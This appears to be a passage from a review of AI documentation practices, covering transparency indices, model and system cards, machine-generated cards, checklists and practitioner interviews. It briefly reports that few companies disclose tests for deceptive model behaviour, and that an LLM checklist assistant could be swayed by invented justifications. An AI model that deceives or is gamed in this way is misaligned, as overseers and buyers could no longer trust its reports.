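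Most of the largest AI companies publish far more than a Hugging Face card, in documents scattered across several websites. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers this wider record. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt for many tasks. The Index gives each company up to 100 points, one for each piece of information that it makes public about its main model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divided the points among three areas:

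- **Upstream** (34 points): the data, computing power and money that went into the model.
- **Model** (30 points): its design, abilities, risks and release.
- **Downstream** (36 points): its users, its effects and the company's policies after release.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report on all 100 items. For six other important companies, the researchers compiled reports from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The first scores averaged about 31 out of 100, so two raters awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed on about 57 percent of items. By the formula above, kappa was roughly 0.75.

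Each company then had a week to respond to its first scores. Many sent corrections or further information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Companies publish some facts only after the researchers ask for them. This makes the resulting reports more useful to buyers, but it also means that the Index's scores partly reflect a company's willingness to take part.

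The final average was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The other ten companies averaged about 30. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, neither company disclosed anything about its training data, its model's risks or its efforts to reduce them.

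The table shows the average share of points that companies earned on selected subjects.

| Subject | Average | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | The mix of languages |
| Usage data | 25% | Where in the world people use the model |
| Computing power | 26% | Energy used in the final training run |
| Impact | 29% | The largest government contracts |
| Risks | 32% | Results of risk tests done before release |
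| Capabilities | 40% | Results of ability tests done before release |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Prohibited uses |
| Release | 69% | A log of changes to the model |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% | Advice on responsible use |

This pattern fits the theory of disclosure fairly well. A list of prohibited uses is easy to publish and may help a company defend itself in court. Strong test results attract customers, and 12 of the 13 companies published some, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results when the model came out. Details of training data could help authors suing over copyright. These incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, because IBM earned every upstream point while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

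The type of customer may matter too. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average for companies that also serve consumers through their own apps. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the model's risk. This fits the theory if these buyers treat silence as a bad sign. The evidence is weak, though, because the group is so small and one of its members, Amazon, scored 39. IBM may also have had less to protect. It reported a total cost of about $10 million for its model, so the details were probably worth less to competitors than those of a leading model.

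Even the better-documented subjects have gaps that matter to an auditor. No company disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which its test questions also appeared in the training data. A model can score well on such questions by reproducing answers from its training data. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the ability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. For most of the 13 models, readers could not check the company's reported scores from the published material.

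Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open model releases. None came with the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source.

### Did companies become less transparent?

The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has reversed, but the averages don't show by how much, because the questions and the companies assessed both changed.

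Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones. Many became harder to meet. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Some became easier, since companies now had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

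Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the Index in 2025, and their average score was 21.5. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly 8 points of the 17-point drop between the two years. The rest of the drop combines stricter questions, the departure of some companies from the 2024 list and any real decline.

Some direct evidence shows a real decline. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the work to the researchers in 2025.

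The seven companies that wrote a report scored an average of 54, while the six that did not averaged 25. Part of the gap probably exists because secretive companies are less likely to volunteer a report. Writing the report may also raise the score, since an employee with a form to complete can obtain and publish facts that were previously internal. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

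Outsiders also miss relevant information. Compared with the researchers' own searches, the AI agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found more than the agent on eight. The researchers were specialists who had spent weeks on the task, so a hospital committee with only an afternoon would probably miss much more.

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December. The latest scores therefore cover models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, and are a poor guide to the documents that accompany current models.

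### Weighted scores and automated reading

The Index gives an organisation chart the same weight as the results of a risk test. In the AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues assign 45 percent of the score to safety tests and severe risks and 1 percent to energy use. Software searches the web for information on each item, and three language models then label the item as detailed, briefly mentioned or absent by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars.

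The largest losses were in safety. The 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for information on deceptive behaviour (four per model), or 74 percent. They lost 62 percent of the points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58 percent for child safety. Some of these losses may be harmless, because the 50 included vision models, for which a test of deception may make little sense.

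The Atlas puts xAI at about 80 percent, among the highest scores, even though the company scored 14 on the Index. Several differences could contribute to this gap. The Index assessed Grok 3, while the Atlas reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1. Those documents concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which carry a lot of weight in the Atlas. The Index also allots 34 points to data, computing power and other resources, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing.

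The automated scoring may also be too lenient. Wan and colleagues found that their agent often retrieved material that looked relevant but wasn't, which experts had to discard. At this step the Atlas relies on a vote among three similar language models, which could easily make the same mistake. An 80 percent score for xAI should therefore carry less weight than the Index's hand-checked results until somebody compares a sample of the Atlas's labels with the documents.

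A buyer should also choose the measure that fits the decision. A publisher worried about copyright would learn more from the Index's items on data, while a school might care more about the Atlas's items on child safety. A single total can't serve both, and it depends heavily on which questions are included, as the two scores for xAI show.

### Long reports in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week, and three writers at an AI newsletter tried to compare the leading companies' documents. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards, which total about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly two hours of reading and 160 times the length of the average Hugging Face card in 2022. The average for all 22 documents was only about 21,600 words, so some of the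 others must be much shorter.

Anthropic's model cards were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, had about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents into trading cards. Campsie and colleagues describe xAI's Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. This is another reason to doubt the Atlas's high score for xAI's earlier models.

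New documents also appear often. The website covers 28 models, 24 of them from 2026. Anthropic accounts for seven, with at least one every month from April to July and two in September. OpenAI has five from 2026, and xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have one each. An organisation that reviews every new version before using it could still be reading one report when the next comes out.

Longer documents have not made the models easy to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that companies reported anywhere from a handful to dozens of numerical tests, and that some concentrated on abilities while others gave more space to safety. Companies often design their own tests, sometimes because the standard ones no longer cover the risks that concern them. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may run different versions, give the model different tools or let it reason for different lengths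 of time, so a higher score may reflect the test conditions more than the quality of the model.

A long report is still valuable to a specialist examining one model closely, because it has room for the test conditions that a two-page card would omit. But a hospital choosing between two models would probably learn more by sending both companies the same short questionnaire and using the long reports to check their answers.

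## Experiments on writing, reading and generating documents

Some researchers have run experiments to test whether documents change how people behave, which counting their contents can't show. The hospital committee would most like to know whether a good model card leads to safer purchases, but researchers have mostly measured earlier steps, such as what writers put in a card, what readers notice and how often people download the model.

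### Prompting writers as they work

Many data scientists develop models in a computational notebook, a file that mixes runnable code with notes and results. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that displays a model card beside the notebook. When the writer points at a section's title, DocML shows a short description of what belongs there and links to good examples. It also displays a warning if the writer tries to export a card with empty sections. Writers can link a section to the code it describes and jump between the two.

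The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had all shared at least one model before. They randomly assigned eight to use the tool and eight to work without it. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand, so the experiment tests the tool rather than the effect of first hearing about the cards. Each person received a notebook and a poor, incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places, which the researchers did not point out. Participants spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and improving the card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card to match.

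Three of the eight people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, noting for example that the model used race and ethnicity, while none of the eight in the other group did. This result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If three of the 16 people would have written about ethics with or without the tool, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task, so a fairer comparison might be two of seven people with the tool against one of nine without it.

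DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Each group had 24 contradictions to find, three per person. The DocML group fixed nine and the other group fixed ten. The only participant in the DocML group who fixed more than one contradiction was the person whose tool had failed.

The tool did save effort. Several people without it scrolled through the notebook to find the code behind a section, while most of the DocML group used the links. Six of the eight in the DocML group also read the section descriptions. With so little time, the group seems to have shifted its attention to subjects that writers usually neglect, without getting better at catching mistakes. An auditor who finds a thoughtful ethics section in a card should still check the card's figures.

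### What writers leave out

A writer may think about a problem but not record it. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, an extended version of their 2022 paper, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) asked eight developers to imagine designing either a system that assesses the risk of lending to loan applicants or one that scores university applicants. The developers first read a summary of the main principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. They then filled in a model card while thinking aloud, and answered questions about it afterwards.

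The developers expressed most of their ethical concerns in speech and not in the card. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the developers had been selective about what to record. Part of the difference is probably because people say more than they write, and some of the remarks answered questions asked after the card was finished. But these developers had no lawyers, customers or deadlines to worry about, and a vendor's staff have stronger reasons to keep a concern out of a public document. An empty ethics section is therefore weak evidence that the team never discussed the subject, and an auditor who can speak to the team should ask.

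What the developers did write could be useful. One advised against using the loan model to automate decisions, since it might behave unexpectedly, and recommended that a person treat its score as one factor among several. Most developers worked through the card from top to bottom and kept raising ethical points in the caveats section, which comes right after the ethics section, so the order of a form's sections may affect what people write.

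The experiment can't show how much of this thinking the card caused, because every developer had just read a list of ethical principles and the analysis does not compare the card with any other way of working. Each developer also used another design tool in a separate session, but Nunes and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

### What readers notice

Readers of a document need to analyse and act on a problem as well as notice it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, defines ethical sensitivity as an engineer's tendency to notice, analyse and act on the aspects of their work that affect society. *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) reports an experiment on these steps, in which 23 engineers thought aloud as they worked on a task with a deliberately problematic dataset.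 Eleven of them also received a datasheet.

The engineers with a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often, without prompting, than those without one. But engineers in both groups struggled to plan what to do about the problems. This is some of the best evidence that a document changes what its readers notice, although the group was small and the readers were engineers rather than buyers.

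The second result matters as much to the hospital committee. Suppose the committee reads that the sepsis alert's training data included very few patients over 85. It could test the alert on the hospital's own older patients, keep it off the geriatric ward or refuse to buy it, but the warning alone gives little help in choosing. Boyd's findings give vendors a reason to put a recommended action beside each warning.

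Readers with no training in machine learning, including many analysts who now use language models, may need a different kind of document. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) presents a card for language models that lets readers explore the documentation and try the model on their own examples. The researchers first asked experts in machine learning and AI ethics to comment on the idea, then had non-experts evaluate a working version. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, report that the study involved ten experts and 20 non-experts, and that its second part compared the interactive card with a standard one.

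Crisan and colleagues concluded that careful design and interactivity helped non-experts orient themselves to a model. They based this on what people said in interviews and while using the model cards, which does not establish whether those people would choose a better model or catch more of its errors.

An interactive card also lets readers audit a model by testing it on sentences from their own work, so they no longer depend entirely on the developer's account. Ten such sentences are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they may be enough to reveal that a model trained on news articles can't handle a nurse's abbreviations.

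### Do fuller cards attract users?

Liang and colleagues tested whether fuller model cards can attract users by adding cards to 42 models on Hugging Face and tracking their downloads. All 42 were already among the site's 5,000 most downloaded models and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

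Downloads change for many reasons, such as holidays and conference deadlines. The researchers therefore also followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in models without them)

Suppose downloads of the models with new cards rise by 20 percent, while downloads of the others rise by 15 percent because students are starting their projects. The estimated effect of the cards is then 5 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the new cards, downloads would have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

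Liang and colleagues made the same calculation with a regression, a formula fitted to the data:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*P* + β₃*TP*

*Y* is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average weekly downloads before the change, so that very popular models do not dominate the estimate. *T* is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the rest. *P* is 1 for the three weeks after the change and 0 for the three weeks before. *Y* changes by β₂ among the models without new cards and by β₂ + β₃ among the models with them. The difference, β₃, is the estimated effect of the cards.

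The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart, and the results were very different.

| | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval 10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

The estimated effect was practically zero in the first batch (2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 percentage points), but large and unlikely to be due to chance in the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were downloading models. But they uploaded the two batches in the weeks of 7 and 14 November 2022, so the three weeks after each upload included Thanksgiving, on 24 November. The holiday therefore can't easily explain why only the second batch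 showed an effect.

The researchers acknowledge that the samples were small, and the two batches may have contained different kinds of model. The first batch was larger and gave a more precise result, so quoting the 29 percent alone would be a mistake. The results suggest that a fuller card sometimes attracts users, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

Even a reliable increase in downloads would not mean that people were using the models more safely. Suppose that after reading a good card, 30 people for whom a model is unsuitable decide against downloading it, and 30 others for whom it works well decide to download it. Total downloads would not change, although the card had worked as intended. A card that exaggerated the model's abilities could increase downloads and leave users worse off. To measure safer use, researchers would have to find out what people did with the model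 after downloading it, or ask them to choose among several models for a task where one choice is clearly better.

The experiment is more informative about developers' incentives. If 40 minutes of writing could reliably raise downloads by even a few percent, many developers would have a selfish reason to write a model card, but less reason to describe the model's faults in it.

### Checklists in operating theatres

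Studies of checklists in surgery have been much larger and have measured deaths. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams used it to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent.

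When the Canadian province of Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists, deaths fell much less than in the earlier study. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that chance could explain. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 0.91 times those before adoption (95 percent interval 0.80 to 1.03). The true effect could therefore have been anything from a fall of a fifth to a slight rise, but it was probably not the near halving found earlier.

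The two groups of patients had different operations and very different risks to begin with, so Ontario may have had less room to improve. The earlier study also had no control group. Some of its improvement may have come from other changes at the hospitals, or from staff taking more care because they knew researchers were studying them.

How the hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part and worked with the researchers to train their staff. In Ontario, hospitals adopted checklists under a provincial policy and had to report publicly how often they used them. A team can report high compliance by ticking every box without having the discussion the checklist is meant to prompt.

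This is a reason for caution about machine learning trials that rely on volunteers. A fairness checklist might work well for a team that helped write it but do little for a team whose managers imposed it. To learn the effect of a mandatory checklist, a regulator would have to study teams that are required to use it.

### Checklists at research conferences

Several machine learning conferences now require authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper, which amounts to a large but uncontrolled experiment. The questions include whether the authors report their training settings and will release their code.

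In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 sets of checklist answers from conferences on natural language processing. After the conferences introduced the checklist, papers included more information on efficiency, settings and results on validation data. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Authors claimed to release their code for only 46 percent of submissions, and reviewers gave those submissions reproducibility scores 8 percent higher than the rest.

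The increase in reporting is welcome, but reporting might have improved anyway as the field grew stricter. Careful researchers probably write better papers and can also answer "yes" more often, so the answers may not have caused the acceptances. The study also did not establish that other people could reproduce the results. If authors come to believe that a "yes" improves their chances of acceptance, they have a reason to answer generously.

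One remedy is to have a language model check the answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and an assistant compared the drafts with their checklist answers. In a survey afterwards, over 70 percent of authors found the assistant useful, and 70 percent said they would revise their paper or their answers. The problems they described most often were inaccuracy (20 of 52 responses) and excessive strictness (14 of 52).

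The volunteers were presumably keener on the idea than most authors, and there was no control group. A more basic weakness was that the researchers could improve the assistant's verdicts by giving it invented justifications. The assistant could compare an answer with the text of a paper, but it could not check whether the experiment described there had taken place. An assistant that read vendors' questionnaires for a hospital would have the same limit.

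### Cards written by language models

Toma and colleagues tested whether a language model can write model cards, using 48 long, well-written cards from Hugging Face. They built one tool to rearrange an existing card into a standard template, and another to write a new card from the files of the model it describes and any research paper about that model.

The researchers asked a language model to rearrange each card without adding anything. To check the results, they split each original card into single facts, typically about 69, and looked for each one in the new version. The typical card kept 93.8 percent of its facts, but the worst kept 47.9 percent. The lost facts included practical tips, such as adding commas to make a speech model pause.

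The tool also invented or misinterpreted material in about 10 percent of the subsections. These errors were most common in the subsections on intended users and ethical considerations, each of which had them in 15 of the 48 cards. For intended users, the tool often added lists of researchers, businesses and educators whom the developer had never mentioned. In ten cards it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section, and in another it listed safety practices that the original card did not contain. This last error is the most serious, because a buyer could take it for evidence of the developer's conduct.

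To test the second tool, Toma and colleagues removed the existing cards and had a language model write new ones, with a citation for every statement. A jury of language models, including the one that wrote the cards, judged 26 of the 48 entirely correct and found a single faulty subsection in most of the rest. About 60 percent of the errors were statements that did not match the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23 percent were guesses, as when the tool inferred a model's language capabilities from its name.

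Some errors came from inconsistencies in the developers' own files. For OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the paper describes an input with 80 frequency channels, while the model's configuration file specifies 128. The tool copied the figure from the paper, as a person could easily have done. An auditor who compares the two sources would learn that the paper describes an earlier design.

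The share of correct cards is less certain than it looks, because nobody checked the jury's verdicts against the files by hand. When the files were too long for the jury to read in full, its members saw only those the card had cited, so they could miss a contradiction in a file the tool had ignored.

Toma and colleagues also report that the generated cards were about 90 percent similar in meaning to the originals, based on a numerical comparison of the texts. This score can't show that a card is complete, because it can stay high even when a whole subsection is missing. When the researchers withheld the research papers and generated the cards again, the new cards scored 0.91 for similarity to the first generated set, even though every one of them had lost its explanation of why the developer chose the training data.

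### Faithful cards can be nearly empty

A machine-written card can fail by including false statements or by leaving out true ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately in *MetaGAI*. They assembled 2,541 cases, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset, and used all three sources to create a reference card for each case. They then gave ten language models only the paper and asked each to write the card.

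Three other language models scored each card's faithfulness to its sources from 1 to 5. Completeness was the share of fields filled in the reference card that were also filled in the new card. The table shows the results for model cards from four of the ten.

| Language model | Faithfulness (out of 5) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.50 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 18% |
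| Gemma 3 27B | 3.97 | 73% |

GPT-5-Mini wrote more faithfully than Gemma but left most of the card blank. A vendor that advertised only a faithfulness score could therefore be selling a tool that writes accurately but leaves most fields empty. A completeness score alone can also mislead, because it counts a field as filled even if the contents are wrong.

Qwen had the best scores on both measures, though it omitted about 21 percent of the fields. It may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to pick out the passages from which they built the reference cards used for scoring. People rated a sample of 100 reference cards and preferred them to unedited drafts, but language models had written all the reference cards.

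Across the ten models, completeness was above 70 percent for explicit facts, such as a model's design and test results, and below 50 percent for subjects such as ethics. Papers often say little about those subjects, but the cards hardly improved when Zhang and colleagues gave the best model all three sources, which suggests that it had trouble finding scattered information in long documents. Current models are much more capable than these, which all date from 2025, and may well leave out less. They still can't report a test that nobody ran, and in the study by Toma and colleagues, the subsection for results on combinations of groups was empty in 44 of the 48 original cards and 41 of the generated ones.

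### When a machine marks the work

The result can depend on who judges the cards. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, built a system that reads a paper and refines its questions until the answers stop improving. They compared the system's cards with cards that students had completed by reviewing the sources and a machine-made draft. Two language models scored both kinds for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, and two groups of three students, who had not worked on the cards, scored a sample of them.

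| Judge | Average for the system's model cards | Average for the human-completed cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| First group of students | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Second group of students | 3.32 | 3.50 |

Both language models preferred the system's cards, but both groups of people preferred the human-completed ones. The preferences were the same for the dataset documents, where the second group of students gave the human-completed versions 3.70 and the system's 2.74. The two groups of people also agreed more closely than the two language models did. The students were not experienced auditors, but their scores are a good reason to distrust any claim of human-level quality that depends on a machine's judgement. That includes claims based on the faithfulness scores from *MetaGAI* or the jury's verdicts on the cards from Toma and colleagues.

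How the system fills gaps is more worrying than its scores. If it can't find the contents of a field, it looks for up to ten similar models with good cards and writes the field based on those cards. It never borrows facts unique to a model, such as the developer's name, but it can borrow intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations.

Suppose the vendor of the sepsis alert never tested it on patients over 85. The system might find three other sepsis models whose cards warn of lower accuracy in the very old, and add the same warning to the vendor's card. The warning might be true, but the committee would wrongly assume that the vendor had tested for this. If the field were left empty, the committee would know to ask the vendor about it.

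### Does automation remove the thinking?

Writing a model card is meant to make developers reflect on their model. The three projects from 2026 compared the finished texts and did not study the developers, so we don't know whether developers who receive a machine-written draft reflect less than those who start with a blank form.

Language models did worst on the subsections about intended users, ethics and caveats, which are largely the ones that require judgement. The caveats were empty in 12 of the 48 generated cards that Toma and colleagues studied, compared with three of the originals. A developer who receives a fluent paragraph instead of a blank space can approve it in seconds.

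Toma and colleagues think a light human check, focused on the weakest subsections, would be enough when a tool rearranges an existing card. This is reasonable because the checker can compare the new version with the old one. It is less convincing for a card written from scratch. Only someone who knows what the developer did could tell that a claim about safety practices was false, and that person could just as easily write the subsection. *MetaGAI* recommends treating generated cards as drafts for people to review, but a busy team may publish them unreviewed.

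A sensible compromise is to divide the work between software and the developer by subject. Software could fill in the licence, version and training settings, with a link to the source of each. For intended users, ethics and caveats, it could show the developer questions to answer, much as DocML does. The DocML experiment is only weak evidence that such prompts work, but they leave the thinking to the developer.

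Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could randomly give real development teams a blank card, a set of questions or a machine-written draft, then count how many new tests each team ran and how many faults it fixed before release. Until then, a buyer should ask the vendor which parts of a card a person wrote, and give little weight to a machine-written statement about risks unless the vendor can show the test that supports it.

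## Interviews with the people who fill in the documents

Most experiments on documentation gave people an artificial task and little time to do it. Interviews can cover people's real jobs, including how much time their managers allow for writing and who reads the result. If an engineer left a question blank because the only person who knew the answer had changed jobs, researchers can learn this by asking the engineer, but not by counting blank answers.

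Interviews are weak evidence of how common a problem is. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners from AI platform companies, large technology companies and consulting firms. Nine of them, or 37.5 percent, used a public template such as a model card. Even if the 24 had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 18 to 57 percent. But Chang and Custis chose people whose work already involved documentation, so the share across the industry was probably lower. Interviews also can't establish that a document improved a model. An engineer may believe that a form prevented a mistake, but nobody knows what she would have done without it.

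Winecoff and Bogen reviewed studies of this kind and grouped the problems into four obstacles: weak incentives and few resources, barriers between teams and companies, limits on what people can do about ethical concerns, and poor fit with daily work. These obstacles can block any of the four ways documents might improve conduct.

### Little reward for good answers

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied what people write when their jobs don't depend on it. They interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. They then sent each participant a 15-page form with the 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*, to fill in for a dataset the participant had recently used, and interviewed them again about two weeks later.

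Of the 11 completed forms the researchers analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. Most people answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details. When asked whether the data had labels and what they were, one person wrote only that the comments were labelled. Five people answered some form of "no" when asked if there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. People who didn't know an answer often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure. One participant explained the general attitude: "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

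The participants saw benefits in documentation, such as fewer interruptions from colleagues. But they mainly wanted to record whether they had permission to use a dataset, and paid much less attention to whether using it was a good idea. Most did not connect the questions with possible harms until the interviewers prompted them, and some needed prompting more than once.

The exercise probably made the answers worse than they would be in practice. The people who proposed the questions expected teams to adapt them, but Heger and colleagues sent everyone the full list. Ten of the 14 participants chose data that the company collects continuously, although the questions suit fixed datasets. One did not know how to answer a question about the collection period, because collection had begun when the company was founded. Heger and colleagues therefore warn against treating the study as a test of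 datasheets. The study is better evidence of how people behave when a form is long, optional and unrelated to their performance reviews.

Companies face similar incentives. A start-up founder told Chang and Custis that documentation was a "luxury", and the chief technology officer of another start-up expected the board to prefer a second data scientist to a risk manager. Some consultants' clients explicitly told them not to prioritise documentation. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations typically prioritise it only when a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation, and *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for it. A hospital can also make a complete document a condition of purchase.

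A document written to meet a requirement may be complete but inaccurate. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners short of time sometimes reuse text from existing documents, even when those describe different systems. The vendor of the sepsis alert might copy a paragraph about test patients from its card for a heart failure model. A content analysis would count the paragraph as present, and the hospital committee would probably find it plausible. An auditor who has several of the vendor's documents could search them for identical passages and check whether each one applies to the sepsis alert.

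### Gaps between teams and companies

Usually no one person knows enough to complete a document. In the study by Heger and colleagues, data scientists who worked with finished datasets often could not say how another team had collected the data. Engineers closer to the collection had trouble with questions about labels and later processing. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Others said they trusted the earlier team to have followed the right process. A document's statement that data was collected lawfully may therefore rest on one team's assumption about another.

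Staff turnover also makes documentation harder. One of Chang and Custis's interviewees described a model that changed many times within a few months before the person responsible for it left the company. Large companies found it especially hard to document older models because the people who remembered the decisions had moved on.

Writers also misjudge what their readers know. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and colleagues interviewed developers and ran two exercises in creating documents, as part of the early work on FactSheets. According to Winecoff and Bogen, the study found that writers may put the information most valuable to themselves first and leave out details that less familiar readers need. Heger and colleagues likewise saw people use their team's technical terms without defining them. Documentation is also difficult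 well beyond these companies. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), an earlier version of the DocML paper, cites a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations that found it to be one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into use.

Inside a company, readers can make up for a poor document by asking questions. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study said that most coworkers glance at the team's wiki page and then book a meeting. Such meetings take up the writer's time and give them less reason to improve the page. Similarly, consultants told Chang and Custis that they often had to make sure the client had read the document at all.

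Winecoff and Bogen point out that asking the developers is much harder, and sometimes impossible, when a business adapts another company's general-purpose model. Suppose a vendor builds a tool that summarises patients' notes on top of another company's language model. If the hospital asks whether the training data included nursing notes, the vendor may have only the language model's system card to consult. The language model's developer may know very little about hospitals. The vendor's document can therefore have gaps that nobody at the vendor can fill.

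### Concerns without authority

Even a writer with plenty of time may not recognise an ethical problem. Winecoff and Bogen, again drawing on Hind and colleagues, report that practitioners often misunderstood how bias could arise in their work and wrongly stated in documents that it was not relevant. Others think questions about harm can't be answered. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study said they "cannot predict the future", and another objected to speculating about harm because people could abuse any data. These complaints are reasonable when the question is broad, but a narrower one, such as whether the team has compared error rates for patients over and under 85, would be harder to dismiss.

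People who recognise a problem may be unable to fix it. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had little authority over products and relied heavily on informal relationships with product teams. They made the most progress when they could present a concern as one of legal compliance or product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result a "minimum viable ethics" because other concerns tend not to be addressed.

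If the sepsis alert misses many cases among very old patients, that is a defect, so an ethics specialist would have a good chance of getting it fixed. The specialist might also worry that hospitals will use the alert to justify employing fewer nurses. That is neither illegal nor a defect in the product, so the concern may lead to nothing more than a sentence in the model card.

Business demands can also determine what the document contains. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study in which researchers observed how an organisation documented its data. Practitioners recognised that racial identity is complicated, but the organisation still recorded race as separate categories with no overlap. A reader who saw only the finished document would not know that the staff had doubts.

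### Forms outside the daily work

Documentation takes longer when it requires separate tools. A data scientist told Chang and Custis about having to write code to answer each question about a dataset, then copy the result into the document by hand. The same person tried software meant to help, but got errors whenever they tried to export its output. An engineer at a consulting firm could not write code and documentation in the same hour because switching between them was too difficult.

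Some teams had found ways around this. They kept rough notes throughout a project and tidied them up at the end of each stage, or made the document a task in the project plan, so that finishing it counted as completed work. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) studied a more structured approach at a healthcare AI organisation, where a team with no training in human-centred methods applied a process to its own models for working out what the readers of each FactSheet needed. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the study included interviews over three months with 16 people involved in creating four models, and they were able to integrate the method. Real models make this better evidence than an exercise with an invented one, but the organisation had volunteered to pilot the method, and its staff may have been unusually patient with it.

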